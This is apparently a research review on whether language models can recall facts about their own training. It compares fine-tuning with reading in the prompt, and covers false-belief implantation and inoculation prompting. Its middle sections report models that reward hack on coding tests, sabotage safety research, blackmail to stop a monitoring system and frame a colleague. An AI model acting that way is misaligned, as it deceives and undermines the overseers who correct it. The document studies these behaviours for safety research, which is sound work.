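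The same study also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers reached after written reasoning. This training did carry over to the second world. With syllogisms from the first world, the model did about as well as when it could read the documents, since it could write down one remembered fact and then the next. The other fine-tuned models also received reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so the rewards alone don't explain the difference.

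Pure reversals stayed difficult. When asked which celebrity was a record-breaking free-diver, the model went through the people it could remember one at a time (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) and checked each description. This avoids the reversal because each check goes from name to description, as in training. But the method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model gets a description wrong, and Chaudhry and colleagues found that it remained much less accurate than reading the facts in the prompt. A model asked which system has data up to January 2026 could likewise run through the systems it knows, and it would do better than with celebrities if there were only a few to check.

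### Invented news

Park and colleagues found a similar gap with their 75 invented news items and 375 questions. They tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest models often answered wrongly even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 billion parameters or more did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

The test conditions favored fine-tuning in two ways. The models could reason in writing before choosing one of four options, so the gap doesn't depend on making them answer immediately. The researchers also reported each model's best result from any point in training. By the end of training, accuracy after plain fine-tuning had almost always dropped to zero, far below chance, probably because the models had begun to repeat the news instead of choosing an option.

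Like Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, they then trained on text that a model had written with the news in its prompt, using about a thousand conversations for each news item. For the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases of the news did little, while passages about its implications helped noticeably. Questions and answers worked best overall. For the larger models, training on questions and answers nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding, but the gap remained in the other subjects (scientific discoveries, records and world events).

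Park and colleagues don't explain why the subjects differ. One possibility is that a new mathematical operation or a change to a programming library has a narrow set of uses, so self-written questions soon cover most of what could be on a test. The consequences of a political event are much harder to list in advance. A cutoff date is more like the mathematical items, while a fact such as "training rewarded flattery" has consequences in almost any conversation.

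As fine-tuning made some models better at answering from memory, it also made them worse at answering the same questions with the news in the prompt, although longer training often reversed this. An experimenter who wants to know how well a model can answer by reading should therefore test the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. In the opposite effect, called contextual shadowing, having the news in the training prompts keeps the model from storing it in its weights.

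### A city known only by its distances

All these documents state facts in words, but *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested facts that no document states. It found that models did better when they were trained on the evidence than when they read it in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on distances and compass directions between real cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. Each fine-tuned model was trained on 5,045 examples about each place, and the examples about City 50337 imply only in combination that it is Paris.

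The researchers then asked what city it was, with no distances in the prompt. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. For instance, when asked to choose among five dishes from France and neighbouring countries, it assigned a 57% probability to the right one, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A model might get such answers right without combining the examples, so the design blocks several shortcuts.

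| Possible shortcut | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| One very short distance gives the place away | Comparison cities are at least 2,000 km away |
| A distance matches one from pretraining | Each distance has a random error of up to 200 km, and then rounding |
| The name contains a hint | Names are random five-digit numbers, different for each of ten fine-tuned models |
| Only one option is plausible | Some questions offer nearby capitals, or other large cities in the same country |
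| The model favours a famous city whatever the question | A baseline uses shuffled prompts, which ask about the other places |

The prompt still provided some help. In training and testing, a system message explained that a GPS company gives real cities ID numbers and that the assistant has access to their names, so the model only had to identify which real city City 50337 was. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. In earlier trials, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul" when the right answer was Ankara, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The 56% therefore depends partly on the model's existing tendency to name well-known places.

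For comparison, they put 10, 100 or 200 of the examples into the prompt of the original GPT-3.5, using only examples about the place in question. None of these results was better than the baseline. Reading examples in the prompt also failed on two of the four other tasks, which asked for the bias of a coin from single flips and for hidden true-or-false values. On the remaining two, about unnamed arithmetic functions, reading helped but fine-tuning helped more.

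The function tasks also show an exception to the reversal curse. After training on inputs and outputs of a function such as *x* + 14, the model could work backwards from an output to the input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it could do this because it had already learned how to invert simple functions during pretraining. No such general rule connects a name and a description.

Four limits apply to the comparison with reading:

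- The prompt held at most 200 examples, compared with thousands in training.
- The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.
- GPT-3.5 was already one of OpenAI's weaker models. GPT-4 read the examples better in preliminary trials, as did GPT-4o in the city task, though GPT-4o still fell short of fine-tuning.
- The researchers chose the tasks to show what training can do, and made no effort to improve the prompts.

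The first limit may matter less than it seems, since going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. The lack of written reasoning is more serious. Exact distances from three known cities are usually enough to fix a point on a globe, and 200 rough distances would locate it closely. The prompt therefore contained enough information to identify the city, but doing so takes a long calculation that few people could do without paper. A current model that reasons in writing might well find the city from the prompt.

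In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the numbers that represent those symbols inside the network. The training examples stated which symbols were smaller than, equal to or contained in others. Here too, the models answered most kinds of yes-or-no questions about further relations better after training than when the same facts were in the prompt.

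The scores were low, however. When training contained only the facts that the answers required, both models averaged 45%. With more varied examples, including false statements, Llama reached 65% and Mistral 60%. These are small models, and like Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B they may be poor at reasoning over a prompt.

### Few statements or many examples

In most of these results, reading tends to work best when a few sentences state the premises, while training tends to work best when thousands of examples share a regularity. When the premises are in the prompt, the model can use all of them as it answers and combine them in any order. In training, each example changes the weights slightly, and the changes that fit all the examples add up. A single stated fact has no other examples to reinforce it, and it ends up tied to the wording in which it appeared.

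Some details of a model's training are stated facts, such as a cutoff date. Others are regularities, such as a preference for flattering answers that thousands of graded replies reflect but no document mentions. If this pattern holds, a model trained on those replies could say that it flatters people, much as models trained on risky choices describe themselves as risky. It could be worse at finding the same preference in 200 graded replies in its prompt. None of these studies tested graded replies, so this is only a prediction.

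Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to check the pattern. They measure what a model gains from data in bits,

Γ = log₂(*p*₁/*p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the probability of the correct answer before the model has the data and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the gain is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. They prove that the average gain, whether from reading or from training, is

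E[Γ] = *I*(*Q*; *Z*) + KL₀ − dec.

Here *Q* is the question with its correct answer, and *Z* is what the model retains of the data, either its processed prompt or its changed weights. *I*(*Q*; *Z*) is the information that *Z* contains about *Q*. KL₀ is a correction to the model's general expectations, which even irrelevant examples can supply. For example, the model may learn that the answers are names of cities. The last term, dec, is the decoding loss, which is what the model loses by using its information poorly.

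Because the decoding loss can't be negative, two upper limits follow:

E[Γ from reading] ≤ *I*(*Q*; *D*ᵥ) + KL₀

E[Γ from training] ≤ min{*I*(*Q*; *D*), *C*} + KL₀

*D* is all the data, *D*ᵥ is the part that fits into the context window, and *C* is the number of bits that fine-tuning can store. A model can't learn more from its prompt than the visible text contains, or more from fine-tuning than the full data contain or the weights can hold. Once the data no longer fit into the window, adding more doesn't improve what the model learns from the prompt but can still improve what it learns from fine-tuning.

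Chlon and Huang confirmed this with a small network that estimates numerical relationships from examples. With a window of 16 examples, the gain from reading levelled off. The gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024, overtaking reading at 256. When all the examples fitted into the window, reading beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every attempt at fine-tuning made the network worse.

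So the account supports the part of the pattern about large amounts of data, but it doesn't explain the unknown city as simply. Thousands of examples would not have fitted into GPT-3.5's window, but the 200 that did fit were enough to identify Paris, so the window's size did not hold the model back. Nor did it in the coin task, where the researchers calculated that 122 flips are enough to tell a 70% bias from an 80% one nine times out of ten. The decoding loss must therefore have been large in both tasks. The theory implies that when all the data fit into the window, training can beat reading by no more than this loss, so training would have no advantage if the model made full use of its prompt.

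Failures on reversed questions are also decoding failures. The fine-tuned Gemini's weights contained enough information to identify Barrington from the film, because anyone could have asked the model to describe each celebrity and looked for the match. The model that searched its memory in writing did this. For small sets of facts like these, the two upper limits are likely to be about the same, so the difference depends on how well the model decodes. The theory names the loss from imperfect decoding and sometimes provides a way to estimate it, but we still need experiments to find out that a model will fail at "who directed this film?" and succeed at "what did Barrington direct?"

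### What a right or wrong answer says about recall

Before testing whether a model knows a fact about its training, an experimenter might put the fact in the prompt to check that the model understands the question. This check is sensible, but its result doesn't predict whether the model will recall the fact after training. Gemini answered almost perfectly about the celebrities when the facts were in its prompt, but failed almost completely when it had learned them through fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 could not work out the city from its prompt but often could after training.

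If a model answers wrongly when the fact is not in the prompt, that is also weak evidence that it never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The model counted as having stored the fact if it was right more than half the time on either task. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass four questions without the article, two in each direction.

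OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. When allowed to reason, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be stored in the weights, but models were much less likely to recall them when asked. Facts about a particular model's training are probably rare in this sense. The storage figures may not apply to them, though, because Wikipedia is a standard part of pretraining data and a description of a new model's training usually isn't.

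The models also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the article, such as which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). But when the prompt listed four possible answers, they chose correctly as often as for questions in the original order. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The result is also compatible with the finding that models store each direction separately. A model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned. The celebrity test gave Gemini no options to use in this way.

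To test stored knowledge fairly, experimenters would therefore ask for the fact in both directions, in several wordings, and with and without listed options. Letting the model reason in writing recovers more facts, but it also lets the model deduce answers it never stored, so Calderon and colleagues did not allow it when they measured storage. Experimenters can also give the model the beginning of a training document and see whether it continues with the fact. This is easy if they wrote the documents themselves, but outsiders studying a commercial model have to guess what the documents said.

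## Claims about the model's own training, taught by documents or stated in a prompt

A fact stored in a model's weights can affect the model's answers and may also change what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with a claim about training, that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in the scoring. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. They stated the claim in some models' prompts during reinforcement learning (RL) and taught it to other models before RL through about 56,000 documents.

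### Why permission to cheat might matter

Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the original task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links reward hacking with badly behaved AI in general, so training a model to reward hack also encourages other bad behavior.

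MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding a few sentences to the training prompt could prevent this. The sentences present the hack as acceptable, so a model that hacks is doing what its developer wants. The model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer leads to other misbehavior. This method, called inoculation prompting, works only while the developer controls the training prompts, so Jose and Stastny asked whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could inoculate a model in advance.

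### The experiment

The experiment used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could get a high score by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In both arms, the system message stated that the model was in RL training and described the two tricks, so the model could read these facts about its training in the prompt. The arms differed only in the source of the permission.

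One inoculation prompt stated that an important purpose of "this RL training run" was to look for flaws, and that hacking was "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another stated only that the model's sole goal was to pass the grading script, which permitted hacking without claiming that it helped developers.

The documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). One, a magazine article dated 2035, recounts how AI companies came to value models that find loopholes. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web documents. The document-trained model then went through the same RL, with no permission in its prompts. Each condition that started from this model had four runs, and each that started from the original Llama had five.

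The researchers scored misalignment as the average of ten measures. Eight came from Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and rates problems such as deception and cooperation with misuse. The other two came from separate scenarios, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

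Models that learned to hack without any permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The document-trained hackers scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than the models that learned to hack without permission.

Jose and Stastny checked this difference with an exact permutation test, which calculates how often a random regrouping of the scores would produce a gap at least as large. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division gives a gap this large, so *p* = 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the smallest value the test can give with so few runs. Comparing the document-trained hackers with the inoculated ones gave the same result.

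Part of the gap existed before RL. Training on the documents raised the model's misbehaviour rate in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and the researchers aren't sure why. That scenario isn't in the table.

| Starting model | Score before RL | Score after learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Document-trained Llama | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

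Learning to hack therefore raised the document-trained model's score about four times as much. RL on a repaired version of the problems, where the tricks didn't work, raised it only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking rather than RL in general. The document-trained model also learned to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. Models that learned to hack from either starting point ended up hacking almost every time, and the document-trained model's misalignment stopped rising once it was hacking that often.

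The original Llama became only slightly more misaligned on this measure, so there was little for an inoculation prompt to prevent. The evidence that the prompts worked is weaker than the evidence that the documents failed.

### What the document-trained model professed

Before RL, the document-trained model seemed to have accepted the claim. It supported the claim more often than the original Llama did in all eleven kinds of question and task that Jose and Stastny gave it. It did so when a system message warned that it had just learned something false, when the researchers asked it to criticise its own answer, and when a second model argued against it for four turns.

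The researchers also showed the document-trained model hacked solutions as if it had written them, and asked whether its creators would be proud of the output. It approved more than the original model did. On average, it was even more favourable towards reward hacking than the original model was when shown the weaker inoculation prompt. From these answers, one would have expected the documents to protect it at least as well as that prompt. Instead, learning to hack made it more misaligned, as if hacking were still a sign of bad character.

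Many of the questions were about the world the documents describe, not about the model. One was about which professional certifications an engineer should get before moving into AI safety. A model could answer this as the documents suggest without connecting them to its own training. The questions about the model's own output are better evidence that it made the connection, but the researchers had to raise the subject, and the answers don't show that the model considered the claim while it was hacking.

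### New associations and existing ones

The documents might have failed because SDF can't influence later training at all. To check this, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents in which researchers discover that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. They trained Llama on these documents and then used RL to teach it to exploit loopholes. On a benchmark of moral questions, the trained model gave consequentialist reasons far more often than the original. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone.

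So documents can affect how a model generalises from later training. Jose and Stastny attribute the different outcomes to what the model had already learned. Llama had no strong link between reward hacking and consequentialism, so the documents could add one. It probably had learned to link reward hacking with misalignment from hundreds of billions or trillions of pretraining tokens, and 200 million more were not enough to break that link. The documents may even have strengthened it, because an article defending reward hacking also has to describe what people feared about it.

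The researchers acknowledge that the distinction is imperfect, because the first set of documents also tried to add a new link, between hacking and helpfulness. The outcomes also differ in breadth, since consequentialist reasoning is a fairly specific habit, while misalignment covers behaviors ranging from deception to blackmail. The control shows that documents can shape later training, but not which of these differences determines whether they do.

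The documents suggest another explanation. The 2035 article praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell people about them, and contrasts them with systems that stay silent. In the RL problems, the model earned its reward by exploiting the tests, whether or not it told anyone. A model that accepted the article could still consider this bad behaviour. This can't be the full explanation, because the model also approved of hacked solutions when the researchers asked about them. The article also may not represent all 56,000 documents.

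### What else differed between the prompt and the documents

The two arms differed in much more than whether the claim was in the prompt or the weights.

| | Inoculation prompt that states the claim | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Present in every RL attempt | Read before RL |
| Subject | This training run | AI development in a fictional future |
| Wording | Permission and a request to hack | Articles, essays and similar texts |
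| Dose | A few sentences, repeated in each prompt | About 200 million tokens, read once |
| Final misalignment tests | Permission no longer present | Effects of the documents still in the weights |

The last row matters most for interpreting the low scores of the inoculated models. Let *T*(*w*, *c*) be the weights that RL produces when it starts from weights *w* and has text *c* in its prompts. With *A* again standing for the model's answer, the two arms compare

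*A*(*T*(*w*₀, *c*₁), *x*) with *A*(*T*(*w*₁, *c*₀), *x*).

Here *w*₀ is the original model and *w*₁ the document-trained one, *c*₁ is a training prompt with the permission and *c*₀ one without it, and *x* is a test scenario that doesn't mention the permission. An inoculated model may score well because it never became misaligned, or because it learned to misbehave only when its prompt resembles *c*₁, in which case the tests would miss the problem. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) investigates this by repeating seven earlier set-ups. As its title indicates, the paper treats this as a serious complication, though it used fine-tuning on examples rather than RL.

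Whether an inoculation prompt works can depend on its wording. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), Jose describes a complex trait for which the only successful prompt borrowed heavily from the instructions used to generate the training data. If even a prompt has to be that specific, general documents about AI development may be too vague. Jose and Stastny also report that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts when it reproduced Anthropic's experiment with other models.

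When Jose and Stastny put the permission in the prompt of the document-trained model during RL, this still reduced misalignment, although the weaker of the two prompts did so unreliably. The models trained with and without the prompt started from the same weights, so the side effects of the documents can't explain the difference. The prompt added something that the documents had not, but it also differed from them in timing and wording.

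The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a model can assert a claim about training without later training generalising as the claim implies. It doesn't show that claims in a prompt generally affect training more than stored claims do. A fairer test would put some of the documents in the RL prompts. If they failed there too, the problem would be their content rather than how the model stored it. In new documents, experimenters could also name the model and state that its next training run permits these two tricks.

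The results come from one model and one set of coding problems. Jose and Stastny expect that commercial developers train on far more text of this kind, which may work better. They note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes inoculation prompting.

### Documents against persuasive prompts and edited weights

Jose and Stastny took most of their questions from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum and colleagues had found that documents did better than prompts. That study used 24 false facts, ranging from invented news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For the prompts, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system messages for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

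The test of generality was whether a model used a fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should give a different estimate of what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Models passed this test for most facts stated in prompts or taught by documents, but mostly failed it for facts inserted with AlphaEdit.

The prompted models did much worse on robustness. In one test, a system message told each model that it had just learned something false in fine-tuning and should answer according to what it actually believed. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment in 2022. The prompted model then answered correctly that they had rejected it, but the document-trained model repeated the false claim. Extra reasoning made little difference to document-trained models, which changed sides in at most 10% of their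 written reasoning, even when asked to look for contradictions.

The warning in this test is itself a claim about the model's training. It was true of the document-trained model, though it had little effect there, and false of the prompted model, which had not been fine-tuned on the fact. The prompted model could also fall back on a correct answer stored in its weights. A model may have no such answer for most details of its own training, so it might keep repeating a false statement from its prompt under scrutiny more often than these results suggest.

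The study compared internal representations using probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the false facts as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A stricter version added 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller Llama model and included most of them in the probe's training. This probe recognised most of the false facts, but it missed all the document-taught ones about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieved those facts, because the probe may partly detect the style of the generated documents.

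Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not truly change what a model believes, while training on documents often does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious, warning that a model trained on documents may still be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. *Believe It or Not* includes an example of the latter. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

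In the first of two further experiments in that study, the researchers told models about SDF, either by fine-tuning them on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method or by putting the post in the system message. Neither version measurably weakened the false beliefs, although both gave the models the information they needed to suspect those beliefs.

In the second experiment, the researchers told models that they had recently learned something in fine-tuning and asked what it was. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes named the right subject, about equally often whether the question called the information true or false. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning that the models brought up the subject too readily in any context. Their usual precautions, adding ordinary web text to the training data and putting a special tag before each synthetic document,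 almost eliminated the correct answers. So a model can correctly report what its training was about without any memory of the training, because one subject dominates its output.

Slocum and colleagues also found a way to stop a model from absorbing false information. They fine-tuned it on conversations containing a false fact, with a system message that stated the fact, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. After fine-tuning, the model no longer expressed the belief when the message was absent. They suggest that the model learned to play a role and kept its ordinary beliefs. The contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues describe would predict the same result, because the message already contained what the model needed to answer. Either explanation might also apply to inoculation prompts.

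Whether a model accepts a claim may depend on the source even more when the claim is about the model's own situation than when it is about ovens or elections. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) reported that models often doubted such a claim when it appeared only in the prompt, but usually accepted it after training on documents that supported it.

### Stating a fact, acting on it and being shaped by it

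A model may state a fact, act on it, or generalise differently from later training because of it. Each of these is a separate test of whether the model has stored the fact, provided the fact is absent from the prompt. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how far the results can diverge. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of rules when choosing crews for trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer.

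When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by decisions that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, both models could describe the rules, and they claimed about equally often to prefer the rules to profit.

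In a related experiment, another model was trained with RL and reasoned in writing before it chose. It sometimes quoted charter sentences word for word that had appeared only in the documents, and then picked the more profitable crew. The rules were clearly in its weights and it could recall them when it chose, but they didn't determine its choice.

The charter also had only a partial effect on behaviour that the fine-tuning hadn't demonstrated. Two of its seven rules never affected the fine-tuning examples. GLM followed those two 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without examples of models following them. These rules were fictional and didn't concern the model's own training, but a description of what a developer rewards could have the same weakness.

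Contextual shadowing could also cause the opposite failure, in which an inoculated model cannot report the permission to hack that shaped it during RL. Jose and Stastny did not report asking the inoculated models whether hacking had been allowed.

Asking a model whether its training rewarded flattery is therefore not enough to find out whether it has stored that fact. An experimenter could also give the model a task where knowing the fact would help it score higher, and check whether it flatters more. To test how the fact affects later training, the experimenter would need to teach it to only one of two copies of the model, then train both copies further in the same way. The task is the most relevant test for a scheming model, because a model that can recite how training would change it may still not use that knowledge when deciding how to behave.

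## Removing clues from the facts, the prompt and the environment

A test for stored knowledge of training is only informative if the model can't reach the right answer another way. Clues that let it do so cause inferential leakage. The fact itself may be easy to guess, or the training documents, the prompt, or the files and tools around the task may contain clues. Experimenters can deal with these one at a time, though most of the precautions come from studies of other subjects.

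### Drawing the fact at random

The surest way to make a fact hard to guess is to draw it at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences. They set up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each attribute the researchers drew a weight *ω* at random between −100 and 100. A decision-maker chose the option with the higher total

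*U* = Σᵢ *ω*ᵢ*o*ᵢ,

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled so that different units can be added together. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height came out at −80, Macbeth wanted low ceilings, which few real buyers do.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was using. These estimates correlated with the drawn weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

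In separate conversations, the researchers asked the trained models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They also asked the original models, which had not trained on any of the choices. The table shows how closely each set of reports matched the weights the trained model was using.

| Model | Correlation of the trained model's reports | Correlation of the original model's reports |
|---|---|---|
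| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The trained models' reports were far from exact, but the original models' were almost unrelated to the weights. The small correlation for the original GPT-4o may be real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.19. Training had not entirely replaced GPT-4o's earlier preferences, so common sense could still predict its choices a little.

Common sense predicts much more about preferences that were not drawn at random. Plunkett and colleagues also asked about 100 new characters, for whom the models had only general knowledge of what such a person would like. The reports correlated with the models' choices at 0.46 and 0.40, nearly as high as for the trained preferences, but here common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports.

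*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found the same problem. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance, and larger models did so more accurately. Training on random preferences made the reports less accurate at first, and only the largest model's accuracy began to return to its starting level. Comparing only the start and the end would have shown no improvement, even though the reports had probably come from common sense at the start and from the trained preferences at the end.

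A guessable fact can make an untrained model look better informed than a trained one. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One test question began "You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients" and asked which common ingredients the model would leave out. The untrained model named at least one of the five for 65% of dishes, because they are so common that many lists of ingredients include one. The trained models did so for about 19%.

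The trained models' low score has another likely cause. One version of the training penalised the five ingredients wherever they appeared in a recipe. Afterwards, even when asked what a professional chef would use, the model mentioned them in only 14% of cases, down from 93% before training. It may therefore have failed to report the rule because the answer required words it had learned to avoid. A better test would use a fact that the model can state without breaking the rule it was trained on.

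Random draws can also show that an existing test contains clues to the answer. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model read short accounts of right and wrong actions and predicted the labels that a classifier, trained to detect wrongdoing, had assigned from the model's own internal activity. When the researchers shuffled the classifier's training data so that its labels no longer reflected what the accounts meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. The model had probably relied on the meaning of the text in the original experiment, though arbitrary labels may also be harder to learn.

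If a random draw is impossible, the fact should at least differ between models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the measurable variation in their capability test was specific to individual models, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. On tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, the figure was as high as 97%. The true answer also shouldn't be the flattering one. When asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general, models put the rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. A model that behaves well could therefore give the right answer out of bias.

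The same method could work for a fact about training. An experimenter could train several copies of a model with reinforcement learning, giving each a bonus for a different feature of its replies, such as ending with a proverb, and then ask each copy what earned the bonus. If the features were drawn at random from a list of twenty, a guess would be right 5% of the time. A generic guess would be the same in every copy, so it could be right for only one.

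Yes-or-no facts are harder to test because a guess is right half the time. But if the experimenter tosses a coin to set the fact for each of ten copies of the model, the same guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right for all ten.

Drawing the fact at random prevents lucky guesses, but other clues could still reveal the value. This method also shows only that a model can store a planted fact, not that it has stored facts about its ordinary training. A planted fact may be easier to recall because the fine-tuning documents mention it often.

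### Cleaning the training data

Documents that teach a model a fact have to state it, but they shouldn't share the wording of the test. If a document contains the test question followed by the answer, the model can answer by completing a memorised passage, even if it can't use the fact anywhere else. If the test is whether a model can work out what its training rewarded, no document should state the answer, because the model could then just repeat it.

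Software can find shared wording. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for AI agents, compares training and test text by counting shared runs of 1 to 13 words. Short runs often match because the words are common, but no 10-word or 13-word runs matched in that comparison. This check can't find paraphrases. "The bonus was for ending with a proverb" and "Replies that closed on an old saying scored higher" share no long run, but each reveals the answer.

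Finding paraphrases requires reading the text. Berglund and colleagues checked their rewritten chatbot descriptions by hand to make sure none included an example of the behaviour they would later test. With tens of thousands of generated documents, an experimenter would probably have to have another model do this and check a sample of its decisions.

Answers can also appear far from their questions. *StudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from 11 textbooks how to solve olympiad-level problems. Some test problems come from those textbooks, so *StudyBench* removed each of these problems and its solution, including any entry in an answer key at the back. This took two passes, followed by a search for remaining copies.

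They could not search the model's pretraining data in this way. Instead, they kept only the problems that the original model failed in all eight attempts, plus 15 that it solved once. This removes most problems that a model can already solve, but a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight times in a row. A model may also have stored an answer that it can't recall when asked.

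Published studies can also leak test answers into the pretraining data of later models. The Pangolin chatbot, for example, has appeared in research papers since 2023, so a newer model may have learned in pretraining that Pangolin answers in German. Experimenters who repeat a published study should use new names and values.

### Cleaning the test

The prompt and the task can contain many kinds of clues, such as a template's default lines and the model's own earlier replies. The table lists a precaution for most of them.

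| Precaution | Leak it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same short system message in every run | Names, dates and background in the developer's usual message | Text that the chat template adds |
| A saved copy of the exact text the model receives | Lines from the template | Text that a company adds on its own servers |
| Code names and unrelated dates | Facts recalled through a familiar name or release date | Recognition from writing style |
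| A new conversation for every question | Copying an earlier answer, or inferring a rule from earlier behaviour | Silent reasoning about how the model would behave |
| Answer options that are all equally likely | Ruling out implausible answers | Lucky guesses at a known rate |
| Neutral file names and no search tool | Hints in files and search results | Clues that the experimenter overlooks |

A short system message is safer than none, because some templates otherwise insert a default message that includes the model's name. Plunkett and colleagues used a single sentence telling the model that its job was to make hypothetical decisions for different people or characters. They used the same sentence for choices and reports, and it gave no hint about the weights.

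The question can also give away the answer. Agarwal's question stated that training had taught the model to avoid ingredients, which was most of the fact being tested. Berglund and colleagues repeated their chatbot experiment with tasks from a public collection and left out any task whose input revealed the instruction. For example, if an input already asks for a translation, a model can respond correctly without having learned that its chatbot translates.

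The order and content of the options in a multiple-choice question can both affect a model's score. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and shuffled the four options so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice. A model that always picks the first option would then score exactly 25%. They also chose wrong answers of the same type as the correct one and on a similar topic. If the fact was drawn at random, an experimenter can do better by using the values drawn for other copies of the model as the wrong answers. Each option is then correct for some copy, so none is less plausible than the others.

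#### Separate conversations for behaviour and report

A model that has just chosen the darker of two condos can infer that it gives little weight to natural light. Plunkett and colleagues therefore never asked for choices and weights in the same conversation. To get the weights, they showed the model two options, told it to consider the decision, and had it report only the weights. They did this in ten separate conversations per decision-maker and averaged the answers.

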